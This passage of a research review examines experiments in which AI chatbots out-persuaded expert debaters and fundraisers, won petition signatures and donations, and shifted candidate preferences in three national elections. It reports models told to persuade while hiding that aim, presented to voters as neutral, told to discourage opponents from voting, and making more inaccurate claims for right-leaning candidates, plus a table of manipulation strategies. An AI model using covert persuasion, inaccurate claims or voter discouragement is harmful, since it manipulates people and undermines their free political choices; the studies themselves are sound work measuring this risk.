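The analysis resembles the regression in the Levers study but also accounts for each persuader having held many conversations. If one debater is unusually good, her conversations will all tend to go well, so 20 conversations with her provide less information about debaters in general than 20 conversations with 20 different debaters. The model therefore estimates a separate level for each persuader and each participant, which makes the intervals wider and a more accurate reflection of the uncertainty.

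### Four groups of human persuaders

| Group | Number | Selection | Pay | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | UK-representative sample from Prolific | £12 an hour, plus £10 for the top 10% | None |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Roughly the best tenth of 1,154 contestants | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes | Four days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations |
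| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better at a major international competition | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research and about five practice conversations |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Staff of a UK fundraising firm | £140 an hour, prizes | A week's notice of the issues |

Before Study 1 of the expert study, 1,154 Prolific workers competed in a persuasion tournament with four rounds over three weeks. They held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 participants, and the most persuasive workers in each round advanced. The researchers modelled the tournament on forecasting tournaments, in which a small group of "superforecasters" consistently predict events better than their peers. Persuasion might also have a few exceptional performers whose skill would not show in an average.

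The debaters included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and averaged nearly nine years of competitive experience. They had also voted to choose the ten issues used for everyone. The canvassers, who took part in Study 3 of the expert study, had held a median of about 10,000 conversations on the job.

Four prizes, from £250 to £1,000, went to the best persuaders in each group except the random laypeople. The researchers also paid the tournament winners and debaters a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect relative to the AI's, so someone who matched the AI would have earned £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50, which gave them a reason to try but was well below what they would have earned by matching the AI.

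### How far ahead was the AI?

The AI was more persuasive than every group. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Group | Conversations | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 1,108 | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 993 | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 1,030 | 8.3 pp (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
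| Professional canvassers | 975 | 6.9 pp (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

Selection and training helped the humans. The debaters changed people's opinions almost twice as much as the random laypeople did. But the AI's effect was more than 50% larger than the debaters'.

The leads imply an effect of about 12.9 pp for the AI, a point less than its 13.9 pp in Studies 1 and 2 of the expert study. They come from an analysis that pools the AI's conversations from all three attitude experiments, and its effect in the third was apparently smaller. When the researchers compared the debaters only with AI conversations from the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 pp, so the headline figure of 4.6 pp is the more cautious estimate.

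Participants who initially opposed the position were also more likely to support it after talking to an AI (48%) than after talking to humans (24 to 34%, depending on the group). Someone who starts just below the midpoint of the scale can cross it through ordinary variation in their answers, so the difference between the groups matters more than the 48%.

The AI was ahead of the humans on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 pp, and significantly ahead in 46 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups that the researchers examined. Its lead was largest among people who were initially sceptical. The lead was 8.7 pp at the 25th percentile of starting attitudes and 3.7 pp at the 75th, probably in part because supporters have less room to move, whoever is talking to them. It was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue.

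Between 4 and 5% of the matched participants left without giving a final answer. In the first two experiments, fewer left after talking to an AI than after talking to a human, which could distort the comparison. To test the worst case, the researchers removed the people whose answers most favored the AI from the group that had lost fewer participants, and the AI was still more persuasive.

### Could the best individuals match it?

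A group average could hide a few people who are as persuasive as an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part in both experiments. The highest estimate, 9.9 pp for one of those 43 debaters, was below the AI's 13.9 pp.

This result partly reflects the method. A typical layperson held eight conversations and a typical debater 18, so each person's raw average depended heavily on luck. To correct for this, the researchers moved each estimate towards the average of the person's group, and moved it further when the data were sparse. Suppose a debater's 18 participants ended 20 percentage points above the controls. If most debaters' effects are close to 8 points, she was probably both good and lucky, and the method might estimate her effect at 9. With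 so few conversations each, hardly anyone could have received an estimate higher than the AI's.

When the researchers repeated the analysis without the correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's at the usual 5% level. Chance would have produced about 16 if every human had been as persuasive as the AI. The low count confirms that humans as a whole were less persuasive, as the group averages already showed, but one of the three differences could still be real.

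The persuaders differed little from one another, which is better evidence that no exceptional ones went undetected. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of people's true effects across the groups was only about 0.7 percentage points, and their statistical model could not detect any differences among the elite debaters. If the differences follow a bell curve that narrow, a new person from any of the groups would have a less than 0.1% chance of beating the AI. An exceptional person who did not fit the curve would need hundreds of conversations to show it.

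### Coaching the debaters

In Study 2 of the expert study, the researchers tested whether persuaders could improve by studying AI, as board game players have by studying the programs that beat them. They invited the debaters back and gave a coaching tool to the 43 who returned. The debaters could practise against the AI and read the instructions it had followed. They could also review their own earlier conversations, see how far each participant's view had moved, and check what the AI would have written at any point. They spent two four-hour sessions with the tool and then argued the same issues again.

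The coached debaters picked up some of the AI's habits. Their messages grew by about ten words, or 19%, and they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation, or 54%. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. Their effect of 9.7 pp was the largest of any human group, but the AI's was still 4.1 pp larger.

The researchers conclude that coaching narrowed the gap without closing it, because the AI's lead fell from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. This may overstate the effect of coaching. The debaters' improvement accounts for only about 1 pp of the reduction, and the rest seems to come from slightly weaker results for the AI in the second experiment. All the returning debaters were coached, so even that 1 pp could have come from extra practice. But the interval includes a gain of 2.5 pp, and eight hours is little time to change how someone has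 argued for nine years.

### Slowing the AI down

The other attempt to close the gap handicapped the AI. In Study 1 of the expert study, debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per message. The AI averaged 294 words per message and began replying in less than a second. Over a median conversation of seven turns, that comes to roughly 2,060 words from the AI and 380 from the debater.

For Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to keep to the debaters' pace. It waited about 92 seconds before each message, with some random variation, and aimed at an average of 51 words. The wait was easy to impose, but models follow instructions about length only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day:

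next target = (51 − *p* × *m*) / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of the planned conversations already finished and *m* is the model's average message length so far. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. The earlier excess and the later restraint then cancel out. The limit thus applied to the average, and single messages could be longer or shorter.

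The limited AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 pp (interval −1.7 to 1.6). It was also 4.2 pp less persuasive than the same models without the limit. The researchers assigned participants to the two versions at random, so the limit must have caused this drop.

With the limit, participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much it had taught them each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of how well the AI had understood them fell by six or seven points, but they rated the AI 7.5 points more human.

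### Did the number of claims make the difference?

The limit reduced the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this explains the loss, because the AI's advantage comes from supplying far more facts in the same conversation than a person can. Consistent with this, groups of persuaders who made more claims were more persuasive, among both humans and AI models. After adjusting for the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale), the researchers also found that humans were only 0.9 pp less persuasive than unlimited AI (human-minus-AI interval −3.0 to 1.1).

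But the limit made the AI write more slowly, write less and make fewer claims all at once, so the results do not establish that its advantage comes from facts. A participant who waits a minute and a half for a short reply may lose interest, and a short message also has less room for explanation and for answering objections. The results do support the broader conclusion that the AI's advantage depends on how much it can write and how fast.

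The coached debaters are a reason for doubt. They made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The table compares them with both versions of the AI in Study 2 of the expert study. The effects of the AI versions are calculated from the differences between their effects and the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect |
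|---|---|---|---|
| AI without limit | about 294 | about 37 | about 13.8 pp |
| AI with limit | about 51 | about 12 | about 9.7 pp |
| Coached debaters | about 60 | between 4 and 5 | 9.7 pp |

The debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI, though they made well under half as many claims. When the AI's claims were cut to a third, its persuasive effect was 4.2 pp smaller. If only the number of claims mattered, and the same proportional cut always reduced persuasion by the same amount, the debaters should have been between 3 and 4 pp less persuasive than the limited AI. The delay cannot explain this, since participants waited about as long for a debater. Perhaps the debaters picked better facts or responded more closely to what the other person had written. They may also have relied on arguments from principle, which are not included in a count of checkable claims.

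The researchers' own regression points the same way once it includes the limited AI. At an equal number of claims, humans are then 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. The researchers correctly interpret this as no significant difference, but the result is as compatible with a 3 pp advantage for humans as with no difference.

The experiment supports the Levers study's tentative evidence that additional claims have diminishing returns. At that study's rate of 0.30 pp per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the persuasive effect by 7.5 pp, but it fell by 4.2 pp.

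### Why earlier comparisons found so little difference

Before these experiments, the evidence suggested that AI and humans were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It measured the difference between AI and humans in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) so that results from different scales could be averaged. The difference was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point, and the upper end of the interval is a little over 2 points. An advantage of 8.2 pp over ordinary people would be far above that interval.

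The average covers very different experiments, though. Hölbling and colleagues attribute about three-quarters of the variation in the estimates to real differences between the studies rather than to chance. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 estimates came from single messages, where a person has time to write as much as an AI. After adjusting for both the model and the subject, the researchers found that AI did about half a standard deviation better in conversation than in single messages. They warn that this analysis may be fitting noise, because it makes five adjustments with only 12 estimates.

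*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment on US political issues with 4,955 participants. GPT-4 wrote some of the messages and specialists in persuasion wrote others. GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the specialists, and more persuasive on some issues.

The closest forerunner of the expert study is an experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues first released in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues copied its pay and bonus for their random laypeople. Participants answered quiz questions for money while a partner tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human partners in both directions. Participants without a partner got 70% right. Those steered towards the right answers got 82% right with Claude and 78% with a human, and those steered towards wrong ones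 got 55% with Claude and 62% with a human. Claude also wrote about five times as much as the human partners, close to the ratio between AI and debaters in the expert study.

In a follow-up, Schoenegger and colleagues found no significant overall advantage over humans for another model, DeepSeek V3. Claude's lead also shrank over ten questions, starting at 13 points and falling by about one point per question. People may learn to discount a persuader they meet repeatedly. Participants in the expert study moved to a new issue and a new conversation each time, so it does not show whether a chatbot would become less persuasive to a voter who kept talking to it.

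The expert study differs from the older comparisons in that its models are newer, argue in conversation, and follow the information prompt. The format probably matters a good deal, because AI and humans were roughly level when both wrote single messages and again when the AI had to write at human speed. But nobody has run the older models under the new conditions with the same human opponents, so we don't know how much the better models contributed.

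### Was it a fair contest?

The researchers' description of their result has become narrower over time. Hackenburg (2026) previewed the experiments in a March talk at Cambridge, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?*, as part of a science of "superhuman persuasion". The June preprint was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. In November, the researchers changed the title to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Clark had called the June results "definitive" in *Import AI 462*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, but he too limited the claim to text. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models were the strongest persuaders in the study.

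The restriction to text matters because typing is slow. A debater who produces 54 words in 95 seconds, including the time to read and think, writes about 34 words a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so a debater could have said about 240 words in the same time, close to the AI's 294. Speech would also slow the AI down, because people can't take in 294 spoken words in a second. If the AI leads because it writes more, a spoken contest could be much closer.

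The platform's rules slowed the humans further. They could not paste text, so a debater with eight hours of research had to retype every statistic, and they could not start typing while waiting for the other person's reply. The ban on pasting was reasonable because it made it harder for the humans to have a chatbot write their messages. But the human results come from experts who wrote every message from scratch, and an online campaigner, who would normally have prepared passages to paste, might do better.

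All the conversations also took place between strangers who would never meet again. Canvassers usually work face to face, where a smile or a shared neighbourhood may help, and friends and relatives can draw on years of trust. The canvassers had no practice on the platform, and their experience was in fundraising for causes rather than arguing about pensions or Ukraine. Their 6.9 pp is a fair measure of what such professionals achieve in typed conversations but a poor guide to their effect in person.

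Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that a richer setting would help the humans much. They cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and an experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Both findings concern human persuaders, and neither comes from comparing people with AI in speech.

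Participants may also have guessed that they were talking to an AI, because it could produce nearly 300 polished words within a second. It seemed more human once the researchers slowed it down. Guessing would have hurt the AI if people distrust machines, in which case its true advantage would be larger, and helped it if they regard machines as well-informed and neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which suggests that the effect is small in either direction.

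## Petitions and donations

In nearly all the experiments so far, the outcome was a rating on a scale. Campaigns usually want people to do something, such as sign, give or vote, and people can agree with a cause without acting on it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both attitudes and actions in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (the actions study, for short). They ran two preregistered experiments with UK adults from Prolific. The first, in September 2025, had 8,000 participants, and the second, in March 2026, had 9,950. Some people took part in both, so the total was 14,779 different people.

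### Signing a real petition

The software assigned each participant to one of eight petitions that British charities and campaign groups were running. These included petitions for proportional representation, against facial recognition, for allowing asylum seekers to work, and for better treatment of mother pigs. None came from a group campaigning for, say, lower taxes or less immigration, so the experiments show little about how well AI recruits for conservative causes.

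Participants rated the petition and the organization behind it on seven-point scales, talked to a model for about seven minutes, and gave the ratings again. The researchers told the model to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants, the control group, instead chatted about a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. Everyone could then sign the petition. To count as a signer, a participant had to enter their full name and email address on the petition page, agree to receive emails from the organization, and click to sign.

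The effects on signing are also in percentage points, but here one point means one more signer per 100 people, not one step on an attitude scale.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Share of their own bonus donated to the organization | +4.9 points (about 8p) | not measured |
| Directed charity money to the organization and not elsewhere | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
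| Clicks in a dull task that earned the organization 3p per click | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The models gained about one extra signature for every eight conversations in 2025 and one for every five in 2026. The models, prompts and some of the petitions had changed, so the increase does not show that newer models are better at getting signatures. The other effects were smaller. The extra clicks were worth about 7p per person, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

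The researchers also reviewed earlier randomized experiments on petition signing. The effects in their own experiments were similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. But the earlier experiments varied widely, and canvassers have to get strangers to stop and listen, while the researchers' participants were paid about £12 an hour to have the conversation.

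It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on AI or on conversation. The control group saw the petition but no argument for it, so the 19.7 points include whatever a good leaflet would have achieved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, used a more demanding comparison. In this study, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India made decisions about public policy, finance or health. Some discussed the decision with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, while the control group read cards that also favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could commit themselves to an action and put money behind it. The researchers found that the model could change behaviour as well as beliefs, though the results differed between topics and countries. This makes it less likely that the petition results come merely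 from presenting an argument, but the variation means that the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings.

### Changing minds and winning signatures

In the 2026 experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is about 4 percentage points, less than half the average effect in the Levers study. Yet one in five participants signed when they otherwise would not have. Many must have been willing to agree with the petition from the start and needed only encouragement to sign it.

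An exploratory analysis fits this explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues separated people who already strongly supported the petition, with a rating above 5 out of 7, from everyone else. The effects on actions were concentrated among these supporters, and the effects on attitudes among the others. The researchers checked whether the scale's upper limit alone could have produced this pattern and concluded that it could not. A supporter already at 7 may never have signed, and a sceptic who moves from 2 to 4 may still refuse. Political scientists similarly distinguish persuasion, which wins people over, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act.

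If attitudes and actions respond to different things, the methods that change attitudes most may not win the most signatures. To test this, the researchers compared each condition's effect on support with its effect on signing. In the 2025 experiment, which had 15 conditions (five models with three kinds of persuasive prompt each), the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the 2026 experiment, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

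With so few conditions, however, these correlations are very uncertain. The standard formula gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.55 for the first and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong link remains possible. Each condition in 2025 also had only about 430 participants, which gives its signing rate a margin of error of up to 5 points. If the conditions truly differed by only a few points, random variation would have hidden most of the pattern. The researchers accurately describe the result as no evidence of a correlation, but in their paper's headings they make the stronger claim that the two effects are uncorrelated.

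The correlations also compare versions of the chatbot, not individual people, so someone whose opinion of a petition improves may still be more likely to sign it.

The results for the information prompt are better evidence because they compare large, randomly assigned groups. This prompt had worked best in the Levers study, and it again did well on attitudes. In 2025, the version about the petition's issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection from 200 other persuasive prompts. But it raised signing by 12 points, compared with 13 for the other prompts. In 2026, signing rose by 16 points with the information prompt and by an average of 20 with the other strategies. About a thousand people in that experiment talked to a model with the information prompt, so chance could explain a gap of about 3 points, but the 4-point gap is probably real.

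Participants' own ratings show the same pattern. Conditions in which people felt they had learned more had larger effects on support, with correlations of 0.87 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026. The correlations with effects on signing were slightly negative and not significant. The researchers preregistered these analyses of information and learning only for the second experiment, so it matters that the pattern appeared again there.

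The information prompt still raised petition signing by 16 points. But in these experiments, filling a conversation with facts about an issue gave no extra advantage in getting people to act, although it clearly did in changing their attitudes.

### Eight ways to ask for a signature

For the 2026 experiment, the researchers took strategies from research on what leads people to act on their intentions. The table shows the increase in petition signing over the control group.

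| Strategy | What the model should do | Increase in signing |
|---|---|---|
| All combined | Use any or none of the seven strategies below | 23.7 points |
| Implementation intentions | Help the participant plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 points |
| Commitment escalation | Lead from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 points |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
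| Identity labelling | Describe the participant as someone who acts on their values | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Anticipated regret | Have the participant imagine how it would feel not to have acted | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Impact efficacy | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | 16.2 to 20.6 points |
| Issue information | Give facts, studies and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 points |

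The four strategies in the middle must have averaged about 19 points to produce the overall figure of 19.7. The strategies differ significantly overall (p = 0.002), but the order at the top is uncertain. With about a thousand people per strategy, the combined prompt's lead of 2.5 points over implementation intentions is within the margin of error. Hackenburg and colleagues nevertheless suggest that combining techniques works better than using any one alone. In the Levers study, though, a similar mixture had changed attitudes less than information alone.

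The choice of strategy mattered much more for attitudes than for petition signatures. Effects on attitudes ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no detectable effect. Since every strategy won many signatures, the researchers argue that a campaign's main difficulty would be getting people to talk to the chatbot, not finding the right technique.

### Asking for part of a £1 bonus

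The actions study compared AI only with a control group. In Study 4 of the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against professional fundraisers in seeking donations. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, the firm whose staff had already shifted political attitudes less than AI had. They chose Save the Children as the cause because AppcoUK had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023, collecting £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

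Each participant had one text conversation, with a median length of ten minutes, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The analysis covered 1,528 people who talked to the AI, 1,019 who talked to a canvasser and 341 controls who chatted about something non-political. The researchers measured the share of the bonus donated, so one percentage point is worth a penny per person.

| Comparison | Difference in average gift | 95% interval |
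|---|---|---|
| AI against control | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

For every 1,000 conversations, then, the AI raised about £213 more than a neutral chat and the canvassers about £66 more.

The abstract of the June preprint described the AI as "nearly 3x" as effective as the canvassers, while these figures give a ratio of 3.2. The ratio is much less certain than the difference, because it depends on the small control group. If the controls happened to be unusually generous or unusually mean, both effects would be wrong by the same amount and the difference between them would not change. With the difference still at 14.7p, the AI would be 2.3 times as effective as the canvassers if their true effect were 11.6p, and 11 times as effective if it were 1.5p.

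The AI's lead had two parts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers (2.6 to 9.5), and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9p larger (10.0p to 15.8p). An invented example shows how these combine:

average gift per person = share who give × average gift among givers.

If 78% of the canvassers' participants gave an average of 64p, the average across all the canvassers' participants would be 49.9p. If 84% of the AI's participants gave an average of 76.9p, the average across all the AI's participants would be 64.6p, or 14.7p more.

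Larger gifts contributed more to the AI's lead than extra donors did, whatever the starting levels were. Nobody could give more than £1, so six extra donors in every 100 people could add at most £6, or 6p per person. At least 8.7p of the lead must have come from larger gifts. However, the comparison among givers is not fully randomized, because the AI persuaded some people who would have refused a canvasser. If those people gave little, the AI's effect on everyone else's gifts was larger than 12.9p.

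The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was limited to human speed and message length. The researchers did not repeat the donation experiment with these limits, so its lead in raising money may also depend on how much it can write.

### Facts about a problem and facts about a gift

The donation result seems at first to conflict with the actions study, in which information was no better than other strategies at getting people to act. In Study 4 of the expert study, the researchers told Claude to persuade with information, and it raised far more money than the professionals did.

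Claude gave a different kind of information here, following the impact-efficacy strategy of presenting concrete facts about what a donation to Save the Children achieves. To take invented examples, the number of children living in poverty is a fact about the issue, while the number of meals that 50p buys is a fact about impact. The fact about the issue might convince someone that child poverty is serious without giving her reason to think that her 50p matters. Someone who already cares about child poverty may need only the fact about impact.

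This explanation is reasonable but untested for donations, because Claude used no other strategy in Study 4. In the petition experiment, impact efficacy ranked between fourth and seventh of the eight strategies. Participants in Study 4 also rated their conversation partner on the seven separate techniques, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on every one. Its lead was larger for planning the action (15.0 points out of 100) and building commitment (12.6) than for showing impact (10.3), the only technique the researchers had told it to use. The researchers warn that participants who felt convinced may have rated everything more highly.

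The AI's effect on donations was also more than four times as large as in the 2025 petition experiment, at 21.3% of the bonus compared with 4.9%. The most likely reason is that Claude asked directly for money for one of Britain's best-known charities, whereas the models in the earlier experiment sought signatures and any donation was a by-product. A newer model and smaller bonuses may also have increased the effect, as participants in the earlier experiment had up to £4 to give.

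### From a donation to a vote

The donation experiment measured a real but very easy sacrifice. The £1 was a bonus that participants had only just received, and a windfall is easier to give away than money already budgeted for something else. Few people object to helping children, so the AI did not have to overcome opposition to the cause. The request also came within minutes of the conversation, while the arguments were fresh. The researchers could no longer detect any effect when they offered the same people a new £1 about four and a half months later.

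Voting differs in each of these respects. It may happen weeks after a conversation, and the voter has to remember to vote and make the effort to go out or return a postal ballot. In the meantime, she will hear from the other side. The strategy of planning when and how to act is meant for such delays, but people in the petition experiment could sign on the spot. The strategy's good result there is therefore weak evidence that it would raise turnout.

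Participants knew they were in a study and might have signed or given partly to look generous to the researchers. The control group had the same reason to look good, but only the treated group had just spent several minutes being urged to act, and they may have felt awkward refusing. Voters in a polling booth, by contrast, choose in private. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand expressed a similar reservation about experiments on elections, saying that "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

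The petitions were closer to politics than the donations because they made demands on government and businesses and required people to give their names. The results also suggest that a campaign might gain more from a chatbot by mobilizing its own supporters than by converting opponents. But the supporters in the experiments had agreed to a paid conversation. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion gives people no choice about hearing the message. Supporters who have not bothered to sign a petition may also ignore a campaign's chatbot.

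## Experiments during national election campaigns

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) measured which candidate people preferred during national campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. AISI's experiments measured policy views, signatures and donations, but not candidate preference. *Nature* published the paper in December 2025, the same month the Levers study appeared in *Science*. It was not an AISI experiment, but Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both studies.

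### Two chatbots for two candidates

Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strong support for one candidate) to 100 (strong support for the other). They also said how likely they were to vote and whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. Each then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them and explained their view on it. In the US, a random half chose a personal quality instead, such as integrity or competence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model that argued for one candidate or the other. After three rounds of messages, participants answered the same questions again.

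| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Candidates | Kamala Harris, Donald Trump | Mark Carney, Pierre Poilievre | Rafał Trzaskowski, Karol Nawrocki |
| Election day | 5 November 2024 | 28 April 2025 | 18 May 2025, runoff 1 June |
| Models | GPT-4o with web search by Perplexity | GPT, DeepSeek, Llama | GPT, DeepSeek |
| What else varied | Policy or personal quality | With or without facts | Four sets of instructions |

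The American fieldwork ran from 22 August to 2 November 2024, according to a referee's report in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), the journal's file of reviews and replies. These dates probably include a follow-up survey more than a month after the conversations. The supplement gives no dates for the experiments in Canada and Poland, but participants in both answered questions about an upcoming election.

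The researchers gave the models each participant's preference, likelihood of voting and chosen issue. They told the models to be positive, respectful and factual, and to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote. In the US, they also told the models to discourage the other side's supporters from voting, for example by arguing that a single vote would make no difference. The discouragement had no detectable effect on how likely those supporters said they were to vote. Supporters who talked to their own candidate's model ended a little over 2 points more likely to vote than supporters who talked to the opposing model.

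It is unclear how far participants expected the AI to try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) reported that they knew it would, but according to the supplement, the researchers told American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. The researchers disclosed its real instructions only in the debrief.

### How far preferences moved

The three election experiments had no control group. The researchers compared people who had talked to a model arguing for one candidate with people who had talked to a model arguing for the other, so their main result is the gap between two opposing attempts at persuasion. If two similar groups of voters start at 50 and one finishes at 45 and the other at 55, the gap is 10 points, but each model has moved its group by only 5.

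| Gap between the two groups | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference, in scale points | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Would vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski, per 100 people | 3.1 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Would vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki, per 100 people | 2.2 | 9.8 | 6.3 |

The Canadian and Polish figures come from the 766 and 523 participants, respectively, whose models received the ordinary instructions. On average, each model in those countries moved people about 5 points towards its candidate. The shift among a candidate's opponents may have been nearer 10 points if his existing supporters hardly moved, since many of them were already close to the end of the scale. There was no neutral group, so it is not possible to tell how much of the gap each model produced.

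The best-known American figure also measures the effect on a candidate's opponents. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. The randomized comparison gives a similar figure. Among people one standard deviation more favourable to Trump than average, those who had talked to the pro-Harris model ended about 3.7 points closer to Harris than those who had talked to the pro-Trump model. Part of that gap could come from the pro-Trump model strengthening support for Trump.

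Bailey and Torres put the 3.9 points at roughly four times the average effect of campaign advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This compares the result for one receptive group with an average for other people in other years. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two formats directly on three policy issues, randomly assigning people to a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or a placebo. It found practically no difference between the chatbot and the video. Rand told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

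In net terms, about one in 30 to 45 Americans gave a different answer about their vote because of which model they had talked to, compared with one in 10 to 16 people in Canada and Poland. More people may have switched, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in the net figures.

### Why Americans moved less

In their reply to the referees, Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump, and to a lesser extent about Harris, so a few more facts made little difference. They present this as a possibility for later research to test.

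Their fourth experiment offers some support. In the week before the 2024 election, 501 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 without strong views, those who talked to a model arguing for the measure ended 22.7 points more favourable (17.0 to 28.5) than those who talked to one arguing against it. For people with strong views, the researchers included a proper control, a chat in which the model argued that cats are better than dogs. Compared with that chat, arguments for legalization moved strong opponents by 14.8 points, and arguments against it moved strong supporters by 5.6.

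Americans were therefore open to persuasion that autumn, at least on a little-known question. But a ballot measure on psychedelics differs from a presidential race in more than familiarity, since it has no party label or rival candidates.

The experiments in the three countries also differed in design. Half of the American conversations were about a candidate's personal qualities, which Canadians and Poles did not discuss. These conversations were less persuasive, with a gap of about 1.9 points, compared with 3.8 for American conversations about policy. Comparing only policy conversations narrows the difference between countries but leaves most of it unexplained. One referee suggested that stronger polarization and the two-party system in the United States might also contribute, but three elections are too few to separate these explanations.

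### Taking the facts away

In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some models to persuade without facts or evidence. The gap between the two candidates' groups fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Telling the models in Poland not to tailor their messages to the participant shrank the gap by only an estimated 1.6 points, which could easily be due to chance.

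This agrees with the Levers study's results for information and personalization. The researchers see it as evidence against the theory that partisans ignore unwelcome facts. However, the instruction prohibited rational argument, counterevidence and critical thinking as well as facts. One referee found it so restrictive that they could hardly imagine a meaningful reply. In one resulting message, the model compared Carney to a ship's captain in rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The restricted models also did less to answer objections in advance. The experiment shows that reasoned argument with evidence is more persuasive than metaphor and encouragement, but not how much the facts themselves contribute.

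### More inaccurate claims for the right

The researchers had a Perplexity model with web access score the accuracy of the persuaders' statements from 0 to 100. In all three countries, the models arguing for the right-leaning candidate scored lower.

The difference in accuracy was 22.5 points in the US and about 6 in Poland, but only about 2 in Canada under the ordinary instructions. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the paper's referees, describes right-leaning claims as substantially more inaccurate across countries, which fits the American result much better than the Canadian one. On psychedelics, the two sides were about equally accurate.

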